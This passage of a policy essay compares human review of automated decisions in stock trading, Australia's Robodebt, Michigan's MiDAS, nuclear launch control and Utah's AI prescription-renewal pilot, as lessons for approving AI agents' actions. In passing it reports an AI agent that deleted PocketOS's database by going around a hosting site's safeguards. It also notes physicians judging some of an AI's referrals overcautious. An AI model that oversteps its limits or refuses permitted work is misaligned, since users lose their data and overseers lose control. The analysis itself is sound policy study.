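By 2010 some programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second. A person who needed five seconds to check each one would take more than 83 minutes to review one second of trading.

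Software could still check the orders, but some brokers dropped that check too. Only registered brokers can be members of an American exchange, so an investment fund has to trade under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for what the fund does. The fund's orders normally pass through the broker's systems, which typically took 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite*, long enough to matter to the fastest traders. Some brokers let these customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of American stock trading. A broker who wrote to the agency thought the share could be as low as 10%.

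The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would place $720 million of orders. Some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that this couldn't happen.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC banned naked access in November 2010 by adopting the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange. The software must reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a limit on its own capital. It must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Unlike the AI model that approves Claude Code's commands, these checks can mostly rely on fixed numbers.

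The broker, not the customer, must control the financial limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The limits apply to a customer's total exposure. Suppose a broker sets a customer's limit at $1 million and connects the customer to five exchanges. The broker can allow $200,000 at each, but it can't raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer has used less at another.

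One broker, Wedbush, told the SEC that requiring filters on all orders would eliminate the speed advantage of going without them. A common rule works the same way in the two-firm model. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's general aim. This is consistent with competition having pushed brokers to drop checks they would rather have kept, though it is easy to support a general aim.

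Large brokers also stood to gain from the rule. Small brokers complained that they relied on naked access to match their larger rivals' speed, and the SEC accepted that the rule might drive some of them out of the market. The SEC estimated the initial cost at about $114 million for 1,375 brokers, or $83,000 each, but some firms expected to pay more than $1 million a year.

Other investors seem to have benefited from the checks. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the checks slowed orders and forced out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders. They passed the whole saving on to other investors as lower trading costs. The race for speed had therefore been raising other investors' costs even when no program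 malfunctioned.

### Trading halts and kill switches

A limit on each broker can't stop every kind of accident. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points within minutes and soon recovered. The main trigger was a fund's algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in roughly 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* reported that the algorithm sold without regard to price or time. The fund meant to make the sale, so a check for mistakes might well have let it through.

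An automatic pause in futures trading helped end the fall. According to the official report, reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause gives traders time to reconsider and lets firms reset their algorithms. In June 2010 the SEC approved similar halts for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By the end of September, order-entry errors had set off halts in shares of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy.

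A trading halt comes after some of the damage, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. It also lets people take over the decision when they have time to make it. An approval step that appears only when an agent does something unusual would use human attention in the same way.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which must let them cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market they use. The European markets regulator, ESMA (2017), considers this essential when an algorithm goes wrong, but doesn't require one button that covers all of a firm's systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) makes markets responsible for controlling volatility and having rules for suspending a member's access. A kill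 switch can't reverse completed trades, and it helps little if staff don't know when to use it.

### Knight Capital loses $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, its software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

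The code was part of Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

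In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a NYSE trading programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to run Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

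Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. By the time they stopped the trading, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

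### Why the rule didn't prevent it

Knight lacked a safeguard the law already required. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior employees saw a large position building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from.

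An automatic limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion of the money as it actually did, the accident would have cost about $14 million.

The rule left each broker to design its own controls and judge whether they were good enough, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before an airliner carries passengers. Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router itself went wrong. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief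 executive believed the firm was complying.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight bore most of the loss itself, so externalised cost doesn't explain the failure. Some other traders got worse prices because of the accident, and some got better ones. The natural check that Narayanan and Kapoor describe works only if a firm knows about the risk. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost, so the penalty can have given Knight little extra reason to be careful. The SEC also ordered Knight, which had by then merged with another trading firm, to hire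 an independent consultant to review its controls, and this may have been more useful.

A second technician could easily have checked the eight servers, and the SEC thought that this could have prevented the accident. Human review had become impossible for orders, since nobody could have approved 4 million trades, but it was still worth keeping for software changes, which are rare and consequential.

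### Whether the limits have held

Ten years later, a mistaken order at Citigroup in London tested both machine limits and human approval. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the FCA (2024). The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day.

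The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the warning the trader received, a pop-up window with 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading. The soft blocks were a clear case of nominal approval. Citigroup's London desk also had no hard block on the total value of an order, although its New York desk had one.

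Two monitoring teams failed to catch the error. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and the other team, covering for absent colleagues, didn't react to 284 more. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Fortune (2024) put Citigroup's loss at $48 million, and the two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The bank cut its limit for a single stock within such an order from $2 billion to $250 million. Regulators had been warning it about its trading controls since 2018.

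Some brokers in the United States also fail to keep their limits tight. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set limits too high for their business or exempt certain types of order. Others raise a limit during the day without requiring anyone's approval, or don't lower it again afterwards. This is delegation creep, because a firm can keep the limit the law requires and still raise it until it blocks very few orders. FINRA recommends checking that software promptly reverses temporary increases. It doesn't report how many firms have these problems, so its findings can't show whether limits are getting looser overall.

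The legal requirement has lasted. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing the rule that stops markets from trading at worse prices than those available elsewhere. It also proposed changes to the Market Access Rule, which it described as conforming amendments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Market Access Rule mentions the other rule in an exemption for brokers that pass orders between markets, so the changes appear only to update that reference.

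### Why trading is easier to limit than general-purpose agents

A stock order has a standard form that specifies the stock, the number of shares, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price, so software can check the numbers against a limit in a fraction of a second. But an AI agent can send an email or rewrite a program in countless ways, and no number in the request measures how much harm it might do.

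Brokers can also measure their exposure in dollars and add it up across thousands of orders. A company using AI agents has no similar way to add up harms as different as a deleted file and a leaked password. Some trading mistakes can also be reversed. In January 2010, exchanges cancelled mistaken trades that had cut the price of Rambus, a technology company, by about 35%.

The most important difference may be that every trading order has to pass through a registered broker to reach an American exchange, so the SEC could cover the whole market by regulating about 1,375 firms. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, by contrast, had a way around the safeguards on the hosting company's website. Brokers are now experimenting with agents that plan and carry out tasks across several systems, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).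 Limits on orders don't restrict what an agent writes to clients or how it changes their records.

Some of an agent's work resembles trading. Refunds, purchases and supplier payments have amounts, and they usually pass through a bank or payment company that could enforce a daily limit. The law could require such a limit without requiring a person to approve each payment. But a limit of $2,000 a day on the billing agent's refunds would only cap the daily loss, and the agent could still send all $2,000 to the wrong customers.

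## Robodebt: removing human review of welfare debts, and restoring it

In 2015, Australia's welfare agency, the Department of Human Services, began a scheme known as Robodebt, in which it stopped checking most suspected overpayments before demanding the money back. It did so because the government wanted to cut spending. The agency had no competitors, unlike the brokers who dropped checks on orders, often to keep up with faster rivals. Robodebt relied on comparing two sets of records and some simple arithmetic, without any AI.

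### What the department stopped doing

An Australian welfare recipient's benefit for a given fortnight depends on their earnings in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the welfare agency, and employers report wages to the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which describes how staff used to compare the two. Each year the department picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. A discrepancy didn't prove an overpayment, so an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay details. The department could claim a debt only after this review.

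Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. It sent people letters asking them to explain the discrepancy online. Some letters asked about jobs held five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given. It then calculated a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10% penalty.

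Staff had averaged people's incomes before 2015 too, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of $26,000, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer tells the tax office only that she earned $26,000 in the financial year, which in Australia starts in July. The computer divides that total by 26 fortnights.

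| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $100 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to $5,850, and the penalty raises it to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her earnings for the months she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefit then. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the computer would have averaged her pay over those six months and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

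Many benefit recipients work for only part of the year, since the benefits support people when they have little or no work. Peter Whiteford, a welfare policy expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in an Austaxpolicy article that students were especially exposed because the tax and academic years don't coincide. An officer following the old procedure would have asked for the woman's payslips and closed the case.

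### A savings target instead of a rival

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by reviewing 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them, so the savings depended on doing this without staff. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the aim was to start as many reviews in a week as the department had usually done in a year. The department met that aim in September 2016, when it began sending out 20,000 letters a week.

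In the model of two competing firms, a company that bears less than 20% of the losses it causes drops review even without a competitor. Human Services bore almost none of the loss from a false debt, at least at first. The recipient paid, and the department counted the money as a saving. Checking the debt would have taken staff time. Even if the check had been free, it would have reduced the apparent savings, so the department had a financial reason to skip it.

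Robodebt, including its later extensions, was budgeted to save $4.77 billion but saved only about $406 million, according to an official summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The scheme cost $971 million, for a net loss of $565 million. The department running the scheme had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

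### The warnings

Human Services tested averaging in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from those staff had calculated by hand. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, but the department should have looked more closely at this result before using the method on hundreds of thousands of people. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law.

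Officials told the minister in a February 2015 briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a month later didn't mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Robodebt was not a simple case of delegation creep, because officials knew what they were handing to the computer, although the Cabinet ministers who approved the scheme were not told.

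In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, so averaging would decide most cases. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager held it back. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

Some staff objected. One compliance officer raised concerns from early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. Another employee told a journalist about the errors. The department still employed officers who could have recognised a false debt. But according to a summary of the second employee's complaint, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, they were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

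By December 2016 newspapers were reporting false debts almost daily. Some people first heard of theirs from a debt collector. The Royal Commission later heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

### The human check of 2017

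The department paused parts of the scheme and, from 2017, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The false debts continued, and over the next three financial years the department used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop," although the manual step had already put one there.

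The manual step may have caught some technical faults, such as counting the same job twice. But an employee who applied the averaging rule perfectly would still have charged the woman in the example $5,850. The check would have been nominal even if the reviewers had been fully alert, because the rule they applied was wrong, so approval fatigue doesn't explain the failure. The Royal Commission accepted that the minister partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image.

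Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then gave him a false explanation of it. In April he reported that the system met legal requirements. Ministers went on citing his report against their critics, and the inquiry helped to prolong the scheme. Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help improve the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.

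Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The department corrected the debt in each case but kept using averaging. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the officials who had requested it did not act on it.

### How the courts ended it

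In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In March government lawyers told the department that averaging had no legal basis in her case, but it took another five months to ask the Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser, about the whole scheme. He confirmed in September that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The minister learned of his opinion more than a month later.

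A second recipient, Deanna Amato, had also gone to court. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaging, and it soon settled her case. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The government conceded because its lawyers expected it to lose, so no judge had to decide a contested case.

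Almost three years had passed since the first wave of complaints, whereas Railway had taken only days to close the gap that exposed PocketOS. Railway's customers could move to another host, but welfare recipients had nowhere else to go, and most could not afford a lawsuit over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Court action succeeded because, unlike a tribunal appeal over a single debt, it threatened the whole scheme.

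In May 2020, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government announced it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It returned $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts. That November it settled a class action for $112 million in compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

A second class action, Knox, led to a further settlement. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. In September 2026, parliament passed a law exempting these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

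The Royal Commission, which could compel officials to produce documents and testify, began only in August 2022, after a change of government and two years after the scheme had closed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six of the people involved. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and referred nobody to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence. The officials who removed the checks therefore faced little personal risk, even after the scheme had failed.

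### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The American state of Michigan made a similar change at about the same time. The recession that began in 2008 had cut its revenue, and by 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 the agency started using a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until August 2015.

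MiDAS and the agency's staff together identified 53,633 cases of fraud in this period. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Many of the people in these reversed cases may still have received too much by mistake. In the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said it had found no overpayment at all in only 5% of the reversed cases. But receiving too much by mistake isn't fraud, and the agency had accused these people of fraud without establishing it.

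About 28,000 of the remaining cases had some human review. Government Technology reports that their error rate was lower but still significant. This suggests that human review helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases from those MiDAS decided alone.

Michigan restored human review after 22 months, less time than Australia took to stop averaging income. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan, but the people it had falsely accused waited nearly nine years for a compensation settlement.

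### Whether the restored review is substantive

Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that between January 2020 and December 2022, the state's agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review, or about 400 every working day. These figures show that staff finished the reviews, but outsiders cannot tell from them how long each review took or how often staff disagreed with the computer.

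Australia's most important change was to the evidence needed to establish a debt. Since November 2019, averaged income alone has not been enough, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. This limit would have protected the woman in the example even from a careless reviewer, because somebody would have needed proof of what she earned between January and June.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended creating a legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to review, and setting up a body to audit the systems. It asked the government only to "consider" both. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, says the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government promised to put people back at the centre of services.

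The government has already changed how Cabinet proposals deal with legal advice and how departments respond to the Ombudsman, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports. These reforms address two of the ways officials hid the problem. The general law on automation has taken longer. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»*, the government ordered work on a federal framework only in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and make them explain automated decisions to the people affected.

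Critics doubt that people have regained control. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), when someone appeals against certain newer automated assessments, the reviewer can only order the system to repeat the assessment. If so, the review is nominal in much the same way as the manual step of 2017, since the person involved can't overrule the method. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is more positive about the reforms. He thinks they protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. The wish for budget savings, for example, is still as strong a motive as it was in 2015.

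More than two years ago the government began suspending some of the most severe penalties in another automated welfare system, because of faulty software and failures to apply the law properly. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government planned to resume them in late October 2026. Officials promised software changes and better guidance and training, but welfare advocates said the government hadn't shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The government could answer them by publishing how often reviewers cancel a penalty and whether it then checks all other cases for the same error.

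## Nuclear launch and prescriptions: human sign-offs that lasted

Australia and Michigan put people back into welfare decisions only after their automated systems had wrongly accused thousands of people. In two other fields, people have kept the final decision for decades despite strong reasons to automate it. Nuclear-armed states still leave the decision to launch to people, even though they might have only minutes to respond to an attack. American law still requires a licensed person to authorise a prescription drug, although software can do much of the work. In January 2026 Utah began testing an exception.

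### The two-person rule

The American military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two qualified people must be present, each able to notice a mistake or a forbidden act by the other. In the underground capsules that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, the crew of a second capsule must also send the launch command.

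The rule governs how officers carry out an order, but it provides no check on whether the order is wise. Only the president can order a nuclear attack, and nobody else has to agree. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

There is no public record of how many unauthorised acts the rule has stopped, and there may have been very few attempts. Related checks have failed. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried dummy warheads. Several people skipped required inspections, and an officer on the bomber checked only the wing that held the dummies. The plane flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. These checks had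 become nominal even though the people doing them knew how dangerous the weapons were.

The Air Force removed several commanders from their posts. The following June, the defence secretary forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, partly because of this incident. Few people who approve an AI agent's actions could expect such consequences for themselves or their superiors.

### Short warnings and the Soviet Perimeter system

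A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take less than 15 minutes. After officers confirmed the warning, a president might have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles before incoming ones destroyed them. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons were shrinking this time so much that the United States should consider a system that could respond automatically.

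The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic nuclear launch system. Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to work. Soviet leaders would first switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communications with the leadership failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. These officers could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

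Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The officers were still a weak check, since they would have had standing instructions to retaliate and little information. But Perimeter also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, because a leader who doubted a warning no longer had to launch at once to be sure of retaliating. Submarines give other countries the same assurance without automation, because enough of them would probably survive a first strike. Russian officers have said that Perimeter is still in service, but there is no public information on how much of it now runs without people.

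### Human control over launch, automation in warning

Machines influence the launch decision even when a person is in charge of it. Computers already combine satellite and radar data, and they have been badly wrong. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

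In both cases people caught the error by relying on something other than the faulty output. The Americans checked other sensors, and Petrov drew on his knowledge of how a war would start. An officer who saw only an AI model's summary of all the sensors would have the same authority but less chance of noticing a mistake. These successes are also a biased sample, since a failure could have started a war that left few people to study it.

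On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries, but it is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It covers only the decision, so both countries remain free to automate warning and advice. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, which also covers actions critical to informing the decision.

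The following month, the US Congress declared in its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that nuclear powers prefer to set their own limits, but don't show that either country wants machines to launch weapons.

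Human control of launch has therefore lasted without a rule that binds every competitor. Leaders have little wish to give up their most important power, and a mistaken launch would probably destroy the country that made it, so that country would bear most of the harm itself. The decision is also extremely rare, so automating it would save a government only a few minutes in a war that may never come. A company that removes approval steps from a coding agent saves time hundreds of times a day.

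### Why a prescription still needs a licensed person

Prescribing is a routine decision that Americans need billions of times a year, so there must be a different explanation for why humans still make it. Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it, and the states decide who can hold a licence. So, as with the two-pilot cockpit, no competitor can win customers by removing the human.

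Payment rules support the licensing laws. Medicare's drug plans, for example, must reject a claim that lacks a valid identification number for an individual prescriber. Prescribers and pharmacists can also lose their licences or face lawsuits for mistakes. Pharmacists have their own legal duty to refuse improper prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, from the law firm Quarles, raises the question of how a pharmacist's responsibility applies when an AI system has made the renewal decision.

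The evidence on whether these checks catch errors is mixed. Bates and colleagues (1995) found that staff at two Boston hospitals intercepted 48% of the serious medication errors made when ordering a drug but none of those made when giving it to the patient. A later check can stop many prescribing mistakes, at least in a hospital, where several people handle each order.

High-street pharmacies did less well in a test with planted errors. In 2016 *Chicago Tribune* reporters took prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs to 255 pharmacies, and 52% sold the drugs without mentioning the risk. Licensing law can ensure that a qualified person signs off, but not that they have time to think, and many of the pharmacists were working fast. Pharmacy software also produces so many warnings that staff learn to dismiss them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that prescribers, too,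 overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, although many of these alerts were irrelevant to the patient.

### What Utah allowed

Utah law lets the state suspend some rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. Doctronic, which offers medical advice through a chatbot, used this law to automate prescription renewals. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, covers 192 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

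A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks a national prescription database, then its AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also refer the case to a physician.

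The agreement removes human review in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, checked monthly |

The agreement listed measures for judging the system, such as how often physicians agreed with it, but set no minimum scores. The first threshold was also low, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug.

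Utah later tightened this condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can leave phase 1, and that the state must approve the move. The state also removed butalbital and the heart medicine flecainide from the list. Even so, 250 renewals can't rule out rare mistakes. If physicians found no serious errors in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

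### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

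The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about what would come after it. The board could only advise, so it had less power over the change than American regulators have over the size of a cockpit crew. The state has since set up a working group with the board to discuss new proposals.

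Doctronic argues that the existing human check is often superficial. In its proposal to the state, it wrote that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than a busy physician who clicks "renew". The pilot could test this by comparing its patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way. Comparing the AI only with Doctronic's own reviewers wouldn't show whether it is safer than the usual process.

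### Results so far

The state published five months of results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

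Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that either the first or a second physician considered appropriate. The second physician reviewed cases the first had questioned, so this method could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the renewals the first physician had approved might have raised new doubts.

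These percentages imply about 720 recommended renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. Human review in phase 1 was therefore more than a formality, but a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal would have harmed anyone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that none of the reported disagreements carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit.

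The sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. If 3% of renewals were still doubtful in phase 3, that would be 30 in every 1,000. A physician checking 5–10% of renewals would see two or three of these, possibly after the patient had taken the drug. Sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but the pharmacist would be the only person likely to stop an individual mistake.

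After seven months the pilot was still in phase 1. Doctronic's leaders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the system to approve more requests, and that they hoped to add injectable drugs once it had proved safe. Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

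The price of a renewal leaves little money for human review. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, which it said covered identity checks and retrieving records. If a physician who costs $150 an hour spends two minutes on each renewal, the review alone costs $5. Doctronic can absorb this cost for a few hundred patients, but a large service charging $4 would probably have to drop the review.

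### A physician's name without the usual penalty

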